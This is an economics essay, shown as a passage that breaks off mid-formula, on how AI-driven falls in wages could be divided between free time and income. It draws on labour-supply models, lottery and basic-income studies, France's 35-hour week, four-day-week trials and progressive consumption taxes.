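If AI could do a worker's job for a few cents an hour, she would give up almost no pay by taking an hour off, so the substitution effect would fade. How much free time she could afford would then depend on what she owned and what other people gave her. Without savings or support, she would be out of work but lack the money to enjoy her free time.

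Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, model a person who needs a minimum income to survive and may have some income from outside work, such as dividends or benefits. In a simple version of their model, her satisfaction is

ln(income − minimum) + ln(share of time free)

Let w be what she would earn by working all her available time. The share of it that she works is then

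½ × (1 − (outside income − minimum)/w)

If the formula gives less than zero, she doesn't work. The table sets the minimum at $10,000 a year.

| Yearly pay for working all available time | Time worked with no outside income | Time worked with $30,000 of outside income |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 55% | 40% |
| $50,000 | 60% | 30% |
| $20,000 | 75% | 0% |
| $10,000 | 100% | 0% |
| $5,000 | She cannot survive | 0% |

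As pay falls, a woman with dividends works less and then stops, while a woman without them works more and more until she can no longer support herself. Korinek and Juelfs call labour economically redundant once wages fall below the cost of keeping a worker alive, even if there are still jobs.

### Forty per cent unemployment or a three-day week

Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, points out that total hours worked are the same whether 60 per cent of people work full-time or everyone works 60 per cent of full-time. He thinks people fear the first outcome and would welcome the second (Lichtenberg 2026, *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*).

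The two outcomes distribute money and time differently. Suppose 100 people can each earn $50,000 for a five-day week. If only 60 keep their jobs, they earn $50,000 each and the other 40 earn nothing. If all 100 work three days, each earns $30,000. A government could also tax the 60 workers and pay the other 40 until everyone had $30,000, but then the 60 would be working five days a week for the same income as people without jobs, and would have no financial reason to continue.

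Even the three-day week would cut pay by 40 per cent unless hourly pay rose. To keep everyone at $50,000, hourly pay would have to rise by two-thirds. Tabarrok's historical argument also depends on rising hourly pay. He calculates that yearly working hours in America fell from nearly 3,000 in 1870 to about 1,800 today without a matching rise in unemployment. But hourly pay rose many times over in that period, so workers could afford to work less. The precedent is much less reassuring if AI pushes pay down.

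Sharing work equally makes most sense when people are equally good at it. Korinek and Juelfs describe a planner who wants the greatest total satisfaction for people who differ in how much they can produce. She would give everyone the same income, but the least productive would stop working first, because society loses little output when they take time off and they enjoy it as much as anyone. Many welfare systems do the opposite and require people with low earning power to work.

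Korinek and Juelfs acknowledge that real governments, unlike this planner, cannot tell productive people to work without paying them extra. In practice, those who kept working would therefore need to earn more than those who stopped.

### Which workers lose first

AI will probably not reduce everyone's pay at the same time. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) divides workers into three groups. Those whose tasks AI can do, such as translators and routine programmers, see their pay fall as AI gets cheaper. Workers whom AI depends on and can't replace, such as the engineers who build it, see their pay rise faster than the economy grows. Workers whom AI neither replaces nor depends on, such as nurses and teachers, see their pay keep pace with the economy.

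In this model, workers displaced by AI move to other tasks at lower pay. They gain no free time because the model assumes that everyone supplies a fixed amount of work.

So far, job losses are concentrated in particular groups. In August 2026, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found no widespread displacement in the United States, but employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Tabarrok said in April that AI had only increased the number of jobs. Fortune reported in July that the share of American adults who had a job or were looking for one had fallen to 61.5 per cent, the lowest in 50 years outside the pandemic, though an ageing population would lower that share even without AI.

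People in their early twenties have had little time to save, so if they lose work, they are among the least able to use the time for leisure. Earlier automation mostly hurt a different group, less-educated workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo, whom Korinek and Juelfs cite, attribute most of the recent decline in these workers' real wages in the United States to automation.

### What lottery winners do with their time

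Lotteries also show how winners themselves respond to unearned income. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, compared Swedish players who won different amounts. A prize of a million kronor, about $140,000, reduced a winner's working week by 1.3 hours, or 4 per cent, and the chance of being in work by two percentage points. Yearly earnings fell by 5.5 per cent of the average. The fall began almost immediately and lasted more than ten years, but winners were no more likely to change employer or occupation.

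Americans respond more strongly. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2024), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, used tax records to study about 90,000 people of working age who had won at least $30,000 in the lottery. For each extra dollar of unearned income per year, households earned about 50 cents less, paid 10 cents less tax on their earnings and spent 60 cents more.

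Poorer lottery winners were more likely to stop working. Golosov and colleagues found that winning $100,000 reduced a person's chance of having a job by 5.2 percentage points in the poorest quarter of the sample and by 2.3 points in the richest. But the richest quarter gave up more than twice as much pay per dollar won as the poorest. They may not have gained more free time, because a well-paid person gives up more pay for each hour off.

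Swedish lottery winners earned about $1.10 less a year for every $100 they won, and American winners about $2.30 less. Golosov and colleagues found that a gap remains when they measure earnings and prizes in the same way, and they warn against using one country's results to predict another's. Both studies show an income effect, but its size varies too much between countries to support a single forecast of how people would respond to AI dividends.

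### Regular payments

Cash experiments come closer to a basic income, a regular payment that people receive whether or not they work. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on a study in Illinois and Texas in which the research organisation OpenResearch gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 randomly chosen people on low incomes and $50 a month to 2,000 others. The larger payment added about 40 per cent to recipients' household income.

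People who received the payments worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and their labour market participation was 3.9 percentage points lower. Their own income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower. Their partners cut their hours by about as much.

Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues ruled out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or looking for work, and recipients did not find better jobs. They felt better than the comparison group in the first year, but not in the second or third. But parents may have used their time with children differently. Krause, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) found in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* that parents in the experiment spent more money on their children and said they supervised them more closely.

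*What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) reviews 122 American pilots that began between 2017 and 2025. Thirty of them chose recipients at random and published results on employment. In the four largest of these, the share of people with jobs fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points, which is close to the OpenResearch result. Across all 30, the payments raised that share by 0.8 points on average, but this figure is less believable because half of the 30 paid 151 people or fewer and the typical pilot lost contact with over a third of its participants.

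These payments all had an end date, but Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. The payment was $1,606 in 2019. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2018) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of similar states and found that the dividend did not change the share of people with jobs but raised the share working part-time by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that residents spent some of the money locally, which created jobs and offset the tendency to work less when income rises. This offset would not appear with a lottery win or a small pilot, because too few people receive the money to affect a whole economy.

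### Why permanent abundance could be different

Temporary payments give people little reason to leave a job they will need again later. Three years at $1,000 a month comes to $36,000, or $900 a year if someone spreads it over a working life of 40 years. A permanent payment of $1,000 a month would be worth over 13 times as much. People in the OpenResearch study spent nearly all of the money as it arrived rather than spreading it out, but they may still have worried about finding work in the fourth year.

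Lottery prizes last longer but are mostly too small to show what abundance would do. The average prize in the American study was worth about $8,000 a year for life after tax, while the average winner earned about $34,500 a year. If each extra dollar always reduced earnings by 50 cents, the average winner would need about $69,000 a year of unearned income to stop working. Few winners received close to that much, and nobody knows whether earnings would keep falling at the same rate with so large a sum.

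A lottery winner can also still earn her old wage, so she gives up as much pay for an hour off as before. Someone whose wage AI had driven close to zero would have much less reason to work than any winner in these studies. But a payment to everyone, unlike a lottery prize, would not put her ahead of her neighbours, so she might keep working to get ahead of them if she could still earn something.

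If everyone had a secure income, a person's friends would have more free time too, and leisure is often more enjoyable in company. We therefore cannot simply scale up the results of existing payments. Those results make it likely that people would work less, but they do not show how much less.

### Who would own the machines

If wages fall towards zero, the people who own the machines can take time off. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that ownership would become more and more concentrated. The economist Thomas Piketty had argued that this would happen in ordinary market economies, because the rich save more and get better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because accumulating machines made workers relatively scarcer, which raised wages and lowered the return on the next machine. But if machines can do everything workers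 do, owners don't need workers to run them, so adding more machines need not lower returns or raise wages.

Suppose the economy and total wealth grow by 5 per cent a year. A rich family earns 10 per cent a year on its wealth, spends 2 per cent of that wealth and reinvests the rest, so its fortune grows by 8 per cent. Its share of all wealth doubles about every 25 years. A family that spends all its investment income keeps the same amount of wealth, so its share halves in about 14 years.

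This argument depends on machines replacing almost all human work. If Imas is right that people will keep buying human-made goods, many workers will still have wages to save from. Also, if the rich family divides its wealth between two heirs every 25 years, each heir has only the same share of the world's wealth as the parent had. And some heirs will spend or give away much more than 2 per cent a year.

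High returns could help small savers as well. Korinek and Juelfs note that the typical American family's wealth equals only about two years of its income. A 5 per cent return on that wealth would replace a tenth of the family's income, and a 30 per cent return would replace three-fifths. If AI also made most goods cheap, the family could live well on the higher return without working. But much of a typical family's wealth is its home, which does not pay it an income, and 47 per cent of American families own no shares, even through a pension fund. Concentrated ownership could therefore leave many people with no income even if the average owner became extremely rich.

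Trammell and Patel propose a steeply progressive tax on capital, which countries would have to coordinate to stop owners moving their wealth abroad. The usual objection to taxing capital is that it leaves workers with fewer machines, which lowers their wages. That matters less if wages no longer depend on machines, but a tax that slowed investment could still leave less to share out.

### Saving now to own more later

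If people expected wealth to decide who benefits from AI, they could start competing for it before the technology arrived. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models this race. When transformative AI arrives, it replaces all human workers, and each household receives the income from part of the AI labour that takes their place. The household's share, compared with the average, is

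(own wealth/average wealth)^λ

The number λ (lambda) measures how strongly a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth. If λ is zero, every household gets the same share and there is no race. If λ is 1, a household with 10 per cent more wealth than average gets 10 per cent more AI labour. If λ is 4, it gets 46 per cent more.

Every household therefore has a reason to save more than the others. Since they all start with the same wealth and make the same choices, they end up with equal shares and gain nothing by giving up consumption. This is positional competition even if nobody cares about status, because households are competing for income.

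In the model, the one-year interest rate rises from about 3 per cent when λ is zero to about 10 or 16 per cent when λ is 1, depending on which forecast of AI's arrival people believe. At first, households save around 80 per cent of economic output, which Maresca admits is extreme. He also points out that the forecasts come from people who follow AI closely, while many households probably expect life to go on as usual.

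In reality, most families could not save close to 80 per cent of their income. The rich could save much more easily, so a real race to save would probably widen the gap between families rather than leave their shares unchanged. The model also assumes fixed working hours. If people could choose their hours, the fear of being left behind would give them a reason to work longer while their labour was still worth something. The prospect of abundance could therefore reduce leisure in the years before it arrived.

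### Basic income and public wealth funds

A basic income would give people without capital a way to enjoy their free time. Korinek and Juelfs think it would be a poor use of money today, because governments can do more good by helping those who need it most. In 2022, they calculated that paying every American $1,000 a month would use almost all of the federal government's revenue. But if AI made labour redundant, the economy would probably be much larger. Most people would also need support, so there would be little point in checking who qualified.

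A basic income could also raise wages while some human work remained, because people could afford to turn down bad jobs. This stops working once a machine can do the job for less than the worker would accept, because the employer will buy the machine instead.

How much tax this requires depends on whether the payments are meant to maintain displaced workers' old income or their old share of the economy, two aims that Jackson and Kanik compare. The invented figures below show the difference. For simplicity, everyone except the displaced workers pays the tax.

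| Stage | Pay of workers AI replaces | Pay of everyone else | Tax needed to restore the old income | Tax needed to restore the old share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 30 | 70 | 0% | 0% |
| Partway through | 20 | 130 | 8% | 19% |
| Later | 15 | 385 | 4% | 27% |

Restoring displaced workers' old income becomes easier once the economy has grown enough, but restoring their old share of income keeps getting harder. If people compare themselves with others, workers who get back only their old income could feel much poorer, even though they could buy as much as before. Jackson and Kanik also assume that taxing pay does not make anyone work less, which is doubtful while the substitution effect still operates.

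If one company controls AI, the government could tax its profits to compensate workers whom AI makes worse off. But Jackson and Kanik find that these profits would be too small at first, so the government would also have to tax the workers who benefit from AI.

Some heads of AI companies have accepted that they should pay more tax. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in 2025 that the answer would "involve taxes on people like me" and perhaps on AI companies specifically. In 2026, OpenAI suggested higher taxes on corporate income and on the capital gains of the richest people. Lichtenberg reports that Tabarrok wants governments to declare an AI dividend and create more public holidays.

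A public wealth fund would give people a share of the capital. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed in 2021 that large companies give shares to a fund that would pay every citizen yearly. Payments would rise automatically if AI made companies more valuable, and people would not depend on politicians to renew a benefit each year. But payments would also fall when profits did, as Alaska's dividend does when oil revenue drops.

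Such a fund would also have to be very large. To pay one person $12,000 a year, it would need $300,000 at a return of 4 per cent, or $120,000 at 10 per cent. A government that waited until wages had collapsed would have to tax or buy shares when they were probably most expensive, which is an argument for starting early. But the fund has to reinvest most of its returns while it grows, so people who lose their jobs in the meantime need other support.

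### Whether to encourage people to work

Some proposals would pay only people who work or do something useful for their community. Korinek and Juelfs think this makes sense only if work has benefits that people ignore when they decide whether to do it. Someone who quits may not consider how much her colleagues will miss her or how lonely she will be. Jobs may also help keep a society politically stable.

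But work can also harm others. Commuters slow one another down, and someone who works long hours to gain status lowers the status of those she overtakes. Where people work mainly for status, a work subsidy would pay them to compete harder. Korinek and Juelfs therefore prefer a basic income without conditions. People who enjoy their jobs could keep doing them, even for little or no pay. Korinek and Juelfs accept that governments might support jobs during the transition, but think that in the long run society would do better to provide companionship and purpose in other ways.

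Losing a job usually makes people less happy and less healthy, but retirement makes them happier on average. This suggests that much of the harm of job loss comes from the circumstances in which people stop working. Someone who loses her job at 40 usually doesn't have a retired person's pension, accepted place in society or circle of friends who are also free. The comparison is imperfect, because many people choose when to retire and few choose to lose their jobs.

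Money alone may not give people a sense of purpose. Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, finds that people in richer countries are more satisfied but less likely to say that their lives have an important purpose. Religion seems to explain much of that difference. In a Japanese government survey, richer people reported slightly more purpose, but volunteering and taking part in community life mattered much more.

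Paid work is not the only source of purpose, and for some people it is a poor one. Stevenson cites research in which people with low incomes felt a greater sense of purpose after they retired. But she also describes how washing machines and vacuum cleaners took over much of American housewives' work, only for families to expect cleaner homes and more elaborate meals. In 1965, mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework. Many later found purpose in paid jobs, an option people would not have if AI made their labour redundant.

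## How laws, taxes and bargaining divide the gains between time and goods

As long as employers need people, workers can take some of AI's gains as a shorter week. But an employee who would give up a raise to have Fridays off often cannot arrange this on her own, even if most of her colleagues want the same thing.

Employers cannot easily tell who will work hard, so they look at who is willing to work long hours. In *Do Labor Markets Provide Enough Short Hour Jobs?*, Rebitzer and Taylor (1991) show that firms will offer shorter hours if workers generally come to want them. But when workers differ in the hours they want, employers treat a wish for short hours as a sign of how someone will respond to the firm's incentives. Workers then hide what they want, and the market may offer too few short-hour jobs, especially where pay is high.

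*Rat Race Redux* (Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor, 1996) found evidence that junior lawyers at two large law firms worked inefficiently long hours to become partners. Partners share the firm's income, so they want new partners who will work very hard, and they judge junior lawyers partly by the hours they bill.

Suppose two junior lawyers, Ana and Beth, compete for one partnership, which is worth 10 points to either of them. Each would lose 3 points by working 50 hours a week instead of 40, counting both the lost free time and any extra pay. The firm promotes whoever works longer and tosses a coin if they work the same hours.

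| | Beth works 40 hours | Beth works 50 hours |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana works 40 hours** | Ana 5, Beth 5 | Ana 0, Beth 7 |
| **Ana works 50 hours** | Ana 7, Beth 0 | Ana 2, Beth 2 |

Whatever Beth does, Ana gains 2 points by working 50 hours, and the same is true for Beth. They both work 50 hours and get 2 points each, when they could have had 5.

Each will work the longer week if the extra hours take away less than half as many points as the promotion adds. If the extra hours took away 6 points, both would go home after 40 hours. But if AI made partners richer and raised the value of a partnership to 14 points, both would stay for 50.

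If two lawyers are competing for a promotion, giving each a right to shorter hours would not help much, because whoever used it would lose the promotion. An agreement that limits both to 40 hours would help. The sociologist and economist Juliet Schor makes this point in Scientific American, arguing that a four-day week for a whole organisation would not harm anyone's career. A union can bargain for such an agreement, but the firm may face a similar problem. The blog Angry Bear points out that clients prefer lawyers who are always on call, so a firm that sends its staff home may lose business to its rivals. This supports a rule covering the whole industry, although clients do benefit from the extra hours.

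Many workers want longer hours. Lachowska, Mas and colleagues (2023), in *Work Hours Mismatch*, estimate that workers' actual hours differ from their ideal hours by about 15 per cent on average, and that more often than not the job offers too few hours. The problem is worst among the low-paid. Bowles and Park cite evidence that most workers in the European Community prefer higher pay to shorter hours.

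Such preferences do not rule out a trap. Ana would refuse to cut her hours while Beth worked 50, because she would drop from 2 points to 0. But she would vote for a limit on both of them. A limit would not help a shop assistant who works 25 hours a week and needs the money.

### What France's 35-hour week did

In 1998 France announced that it would cut the standard working week from 39 hours to 35 without cutting weekly pay. The rule took effect in 2000 for firms with at least 20 workers and in 2002 for smaller ones. Employers could still ask for longer weeks if they paid extra for overtime. The government hoped to reduce unemployment by spreading the work among more people, and it cut payroll taxes on low-paid jobs at firms that signed an agreement to adopt the shorter week.

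Employers did not hire the 11.4 per cent more people they would have needed if the amount of work had been fixed (39/35). Carry, Montialoux and colleagues compared firms just above and just below the size limit, before and after 2000, in *The Effects of a Shorter Workweek on Employment, Output, and Productivity* (2026). They also separated the effect of the shorter week from that of the tax cuts, using differences in how many full-time and low-paid staff firms had.

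| | Shorter week with tax cuts | Shorter week alone |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | no change | −4% |
| Total hours worked | −6% | −9.5% |
| Output (value added) | −1% | −1.6% |

These are averages over all the larger firms, including those that had not switched by 2001 or would have switched anyway. The effects were about three times as large at firms that switched because of the law. Without the tax cuts, such a firm would have lost around 11 per cent of its jobs. Each job that the tax cuts saved cost the government 63 per cent of a year's pay, before counting any savings on benefits.

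Output fell much less than hours. Some of the difference came from a shift towards skilled staff, but Carry and colleagues find that productivity still rose by about 2 per cent after allowing for this. Workers also gave up some pay for their extra free time. Hourly pay at the firms that switched because of the law rose by only about 5 per cent, less than half the rise needed to keep everyone's weekly pay the same, seemingly because pay had grown more slowly before the law took effect.

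In another presentation of the same research, *The Unequal Effects of Shorter Workweeks*, Roussille, Carry and colleagues (2026) report that less-skilled workers lost both jobs and earnings. Firms hired enough extra skilled staff to make up for skilled workers' shorter hours, and skilled workers' earnings did not change. About 70 per cent of the lost output came out of less-skilled workers' total pay and 30 per cent out of profits.

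Estevão and Sá (2008) also found that the law had no effect on total employment, but that it increased turnover because large firms shed workers who had become more expensive. Tondini (2023), in *The employment effects of working time reductions*, studied five national reforms in Europe between 1995 and 2007. Hours fell and hourly pay rose in the industries most affected, but employment did not increase.

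The French law did better at giving people free time. According to the P2P Foundation's summary of a 2006 review by Anders Hayden, most employees on a 35-hour week said their quality of life had improved, though some low-paid workers suffered from less predictable schedules and more intense work.

It is unclear whether men or women gained more from the shorter week, because studies conflict. Estevão and Sá found that women may have benefited but men did not, and that managers may have been worse off. Anthony Lepinteur found nearly the opposite in France, where men became more satisfied with their jobs, free time and working conditions but women did not, according to Rispal and Perona (2017) in *Réduction du temps de travail et bien-être des travailleurs*. In Portugal, which cut its week from 44 hours to 40 in 1996, he found roughly the reverse.

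### What four-day-week trials can show

Trials of a four-day week have had more encouraging results. The largest, published in July 2025, covered 2,896 employees at 141 companies in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* reports that each company spent about eight weeks cutting time-wasting activities such as needless meetings, then shortened the week for six months without cutting pay. Staff reported less burnout, more job satisfaction and better mental and physical health. The gains remained a year after the start, and more than 90 per cent of the companies kept the shorter week.

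HealthDay's *Four-Day Work Week Benefits Workers, Employers, Study Says* reports that the working week shrank by about five hours on average, less than a full working day. People whose hours fell more reported larger gains. This makes it more likely that the free time itself helped, but the people who cut their hours most may also have had jobs that were easier to reorganise.

All the companies in the trial had volunteered. A software firm with too many meetings can drop some of them and produce as much in four days, so it has good reason to volunteer. A care home that keeps one person on duty around the clock has to fill 168 hours a week. That takes 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks but 5.25 on 32-hour weeks, a quarter more, and cutting meetings would not reduce the number. The results are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a law shortened the working week for both.

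The four-day week trial compared participating organisations with only 12 companies that kept their usual hours, according to the Science Media Centre's *Global study finds 4-day work week linked to improved wellbeing*, and many of the participants were non-profits. Employees rated their own well-being and knew that good results might let them keep their day off. The trial did not measure company-wide productivity.

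Earlier trials have similar weaknesses. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, a review of this research, describes an Icelandic trial that cut the working week from 40 hours to 35 or 36 for 2,500 people and compared them with only 354 others. A 2022 British trial of 61 companies had no comparison group. A CEPR column on working-time laws in Europe warns that trials companies choose to join may not provide the evidence governments need.

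*AI will not give you Fridays off* (Schawbel, 2026) describes a trial of a four-day week at 33 businesses, after which 42 per cent of employees said they would want a raise of 26 to 50 per cent to go back to five days. Five days is 25 per cent more work than four, so they were asking for more pay per day than they already earned. Another 13 per cent said no sum would be enough. Revenue rose by 8 per cent during the trial, but without a comparison group we cannot tell whether the shorter week affected it.

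A company that offers a four-day week while its rivals demand five days can also recruit better staff and keep them longer. It would lose this advantage if every company did the same. But a trial at one company may miss benefits that come only when everyone has the same day off, such as spending it with friends.

### New laws and plans for a shorter week

Several countries have recently shortened the legal week, mostly from a much higher starting point. According to Carry and colleagues, Mexico passed a law in 2026 cutting the week from 48 hours to 40, following Colombia in 2021 (48 to 42) and Chile in 2023 (45 to 40). All three laws keep weekly pay the same, and none offers employers a payroll tax cut. Mexico's change raises hourly pay by 20 per cent for someone who worked the full 48 hours, so the French results suggest that less-skilled workers in Mexico could lose jobs. Spain's parliament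 blocked a shorter week in 2025, after the government offered employers nothing to offset the cost, and Brazil was still debating one in mid-2026.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Mark Takano reintroduced a bill for a 32-hour week in September 2026, arguing that workers should share in the gains from AI. The bill would lower the weekly threshold for overtime pay from 40 hours to 32 over four years (Sataua, 2026, *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers*). Employers would also owe overtime after eight hours in a day and double pay after twelve, and could not cut weekly pay or benefits because of the change. The AFL-CIO, the country's main union federation, supports the bill, according to Sanders's office.

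A worker who earns $800 for a 40-hour week would earn the same for 32 hours, so her hourly rate would rise from $20 to $25. If her employer still wanted 40 hours, the last eight would cost $37.50 each, bringing her weekly pay to $1,100. To break even, her employer would need 25 per cent more output per hour if she worked 32 hours, or 37.5 per cent more if she worked 40.

The bill covers only employees entitled to overtime pay, which leaves out most lawyers and many other well-paid professionals. Rebitzer and Taylor expect the shortage of short-hour jobs to be worst in those professions. The bill would cover most low-paid workers, who more often want extra hours. France at least gave its managers more days off.

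The economist Dean Baker argues that even very rapid progress in AI need not cause mass unemployment, because countries can shorten the working year. In *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang* (2026), he considers 150 million Americans working 1,800 hours a year and supposes that AI raises their productivity by a third. They could then produce the same output in 1,350 hours each, still only slightly more than Germans work now. Baker gives the figure as 1,200 hours, but that would require productivity to rise by half.

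Baker's example turns the whole gain into free time rather than higher pay. People have not chosen this in the past. Under Boppart and Krusell's rule, with ν at 0.22, a gain of a third would cut the American working year by only 6 per cent, to about 1,690 hours. Baker may be right that business interests have blocked shorter hours in the United States, but workers would probably want some of the gain as money.

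AI will also save much more time in some jobs than in others. Roger Wessman argues in MustRead's *32 tunnin työviikko?* (2026) that shorter hours will therefore not help displaced workers much. Suppose ten translators and ten nurses each work 40 hours a week, and AI does half the translators' work but none of the nurses'. The remaining 200 hours of translation would employ five translators at 40 hours a week or six at 32. A 32-hour week would also cut nursing by 80 hours, so the hospital would need two or three more nurses. The four translators still out of work could not fill those jobs without retraining.

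Schor's forecast also implies uneven gains. Sataua reports Schor's estimate that AI could allow 35 million American workers to move to a 32-hour week within ten years, but they make up only 28 per cent of the workforce.

Several business leaders also expect shorter working weeks. According to Schawbel, Jamie Dimon, head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, predicts a week of three and a half or four days within a few decades, and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has suggested two days. Schawbel thinks they are almost certainly wrong, because companies have usually used new technology to produce more. He cites Mark Dixon, head of the office company IWG, who says businesses cannot afford to pay people the same for fewer hours.

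TechRadar's *OpenAI says AI could mean a 4-day week* reports that OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026 proposed that governments encourage employers and unions to try a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. The trials would have to "hold output and service levels constant", and successful ones could become permanent. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that critics saw the paper's ideas as cover for avoiding regulation. The proposal would not bind employers. It also leaves out workplaces where AI raises hourly output by a tenth, although their staff could work about three and a half hours less each week for the same pay.

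Henry Ford gave his factory workers a five-day, 40-hour week in 1926, 12 years before Congress passed the law that made 40 hours standard. Schawbel's objection is therefore too strong if it means that employers never give time back. But few large employers had adopted the 40-hour week before Ford, and the law extended it to others.

### Taxing the spending that people try to match

A government can also tax the spending that makes people want to work longer, without regulating their hours. Bowles and Park show that the design of the tax matters, because a flat tax on everyone's spending does not reduce the pressure to keep up with the rich.

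In the model's earlier example, a worker earns $20 an hour and compares herself with rich people who spend $3,000 a week. She works 30 + 0.05 × (spending of the rich)/(her hourly pay) hours a week. The table adds taxes on spending, so "hourly pay" now means what an hour's work buys after tax.

| Tax on spending | Worker's hourly pay | Weekly spending of the rich | Worker's weekly hours |
|---|---|---|---|
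| None | $20 | $3,000 | 37.5 |
| 20% for everyone | $16 | $2,400 | 37.5 |
| 20% for the worker, 50% for the rich | $16 | $1,500 | 34.7 |
| 50% for the rich only | $20 | $1,500 | 33.75 |

The flat tax reduces what the worker can buy and what she is trying to match by the same proportion, so she works as long as before. A progressive tax, with a higher rate for people who spend more, narrows the gap between the two. It does not change the hours of the rich in this model, because its income and substitution effects cancel out for them.

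Bowles and Park also calculate the tax on the rich that would give people the greatest total satisfaction:

best tax rate = 1 − 1/(n × v × w)

Here n is the number of other people for each rich person, v again measures how strongly people compare themselves with the rich, and w is the pay of the rich divided by other people's pay. With v at 0.05 and w at 5, the best rate is zero when n is 4, 56 per cent when n is 9 and 79 per cent when n is 19. If AI doubled the pay ratio to 10, the best rate with n at 9 would rise from 56 to 78 per cent.

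These rates are illustrations, since nobody in the model saves or moves abroad. The formula also assigns no value to the money raised, so a government that spent it well would have reason to set a higher rate. But the formula explains why Bowles and Park want to tax the rich more heavily than others, because spending by the rich affects everyone below them, while nobody tries to match the spending of the poorest.

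The result depends on people comparing themselves only with those above them. If everyone compares themselves with everyone else, a flat tax can work, provided the government returns the revenue in equal amounts. In Arrow and Dasgupta's example of overwork, a 50 per cent tax with equal repayments would cut the share of time everyone works from a half to the ideal third, because it makes each person take account of the harm her spending does to others.

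Robert Frank has proposed a tax on consumption. In a progressive version, a family would report its income, subtract what it had saved and pay tax on the rest, at rates that rose with its spending. Suppose the top rate is 50 per cent and several rich neighbours each plan to spend $300,000 on extending their houses. With the tax, each extension would cost $450,000. If they all built $200,000 extensions instead, each would pay $300,000 including tax, and their houses would still rank in the same order. The government would collect $100,000 from each neighbour, and builders could do other work.

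A tax on total spending avoids one common objection, that governments cannot tell which goods people buy for status, because it treats all goods alike. A watch may be a family heirloom or a way to show off wealth, and a big house may be home to five children. Governments have to make such judgments if they tax luxuries one by one or limit house sizes, as the village of Mamaroneck in New York did to discourage competition for status. But a tax on total spending also falls on a family with large medical bills unless the law makes exceptions.

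People can still compete in ways that the tax does not cover. If a government taxes yachts, the rich can buy paintings instead. If it taxes all spending but exempts saving, they can compete more cheaply over who owns the most. This would be a serious drawback if AI made ownership the main source of income, because a tax designed to reduce competition over consumption could then help concentrate wealth further. A government might need to tax large fortunes as well.

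The desire for status also motivates useful work. A surgeon who works late to afford a grander house treats more patients, and an inventor may work to become richer than her rivals. Taxing what they buy could weaken that motive. In the model of South Korean tutoring, taxing education reduced the rivalry but also left later generations less educated. Such losses would be smaller if people care mainly about rank, as Basu assumes in his case for an accordion tax.

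Even an effective progressive tax would probably not shorten the working week by much. Taken literally, Bowles and Park's main estimate implies that a large fall in inequality, of one standard deviation, would cut a 40-hour week by less than an hour and a half. Better reasons for such a tax may be that it raises money and reduces wasteful spending.

Bowles and Park point out that a government that wanted higher output could also use the same rivalry to make people work more. It could shift taxes from the rich to everyone else, who would then work longer to keep up with the rich.

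### Whether competition undoes national limits

A national law solves part of the problem for firms, because it also applies to their rivals at home, though not to those abroad. Suppose a country adopts a 32-hour week at the old weekly pay, which raises hourly pay by 25 per cent, and AI then lets workers everywhere produce 25 per cent more per hour. Firms in that country pay the same for labour per unit of output as before. Firms abroad that keep 40-hour weeks at the old pay spend 20 per cent less per unit, so they can cut their prices.

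That disadvantage disappears if foreign workers receive their share of the gain as a 25 per cent raise. Labour then costs both sets of firms the same, although one country has taken its gain as time and the other as goods. Competition threatens the shorter week mainly when workers elsewhere get neither shorter hours nor higher pay. A country can also protect its exports by letting pay grow more slowly, as seems to have happened in France. Germans work about a quarter fewer hours a year than Americans, so trade does not force every country to work the same hours.

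Countries can agree on limits on working time. The European right to at least four weeks of paid leave covers many countries that trade heavily with one another, so none of them can gain an advantage over the others by abolishing it. Agreement would be harder between governments that see each other as military rivals, because a country that works longer can afford more weapons.

A spending tax on income minus saving covers what residents buy abroad, but not what they buy after they emigrate. The very rich, whose spending Bowles and Park most want to tax, can move more easily than most people.

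Competition from machines may limit laws on working hours more than competition from foreign workers does. If a machine can do a job for $22 an hour, an employer will keep a worker who costs $20 but replace one who costs $25. A shorter week at the same weekly pay raises a worker's hourly cost, so it could lead employers to replace people sooner. A government could delay this by paying part of the wage, as France did through its tax cuts, but the subsidy would have to grow as machines got cheaper.

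## What each outcome would mean for economic and political stability

Workers who lose their jobs to machines have less to spend, so firms that replace their staff may also lose customers. Fortune (2026) describes a fictional scenario by the research firm Citrini in which AI takes over so much office work that American unemployment reaches 10.2 per cent in 2028 and share prices fall by 38 per cent. Office workers matter so much in this scenario because they account for about three-quarters of Americans' non-essential spending.

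### Whether spending would collapse

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas illustrates the danger with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. If machines take over the fishing, the workers can all pick coconuts, but once machines do that too, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day, so the owners buy 200 items, although the machines could produce 10,000.

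In his model, one person's spending is another's income, so

output = baseline spending / (1 − average share of an extra dollar that people spend)

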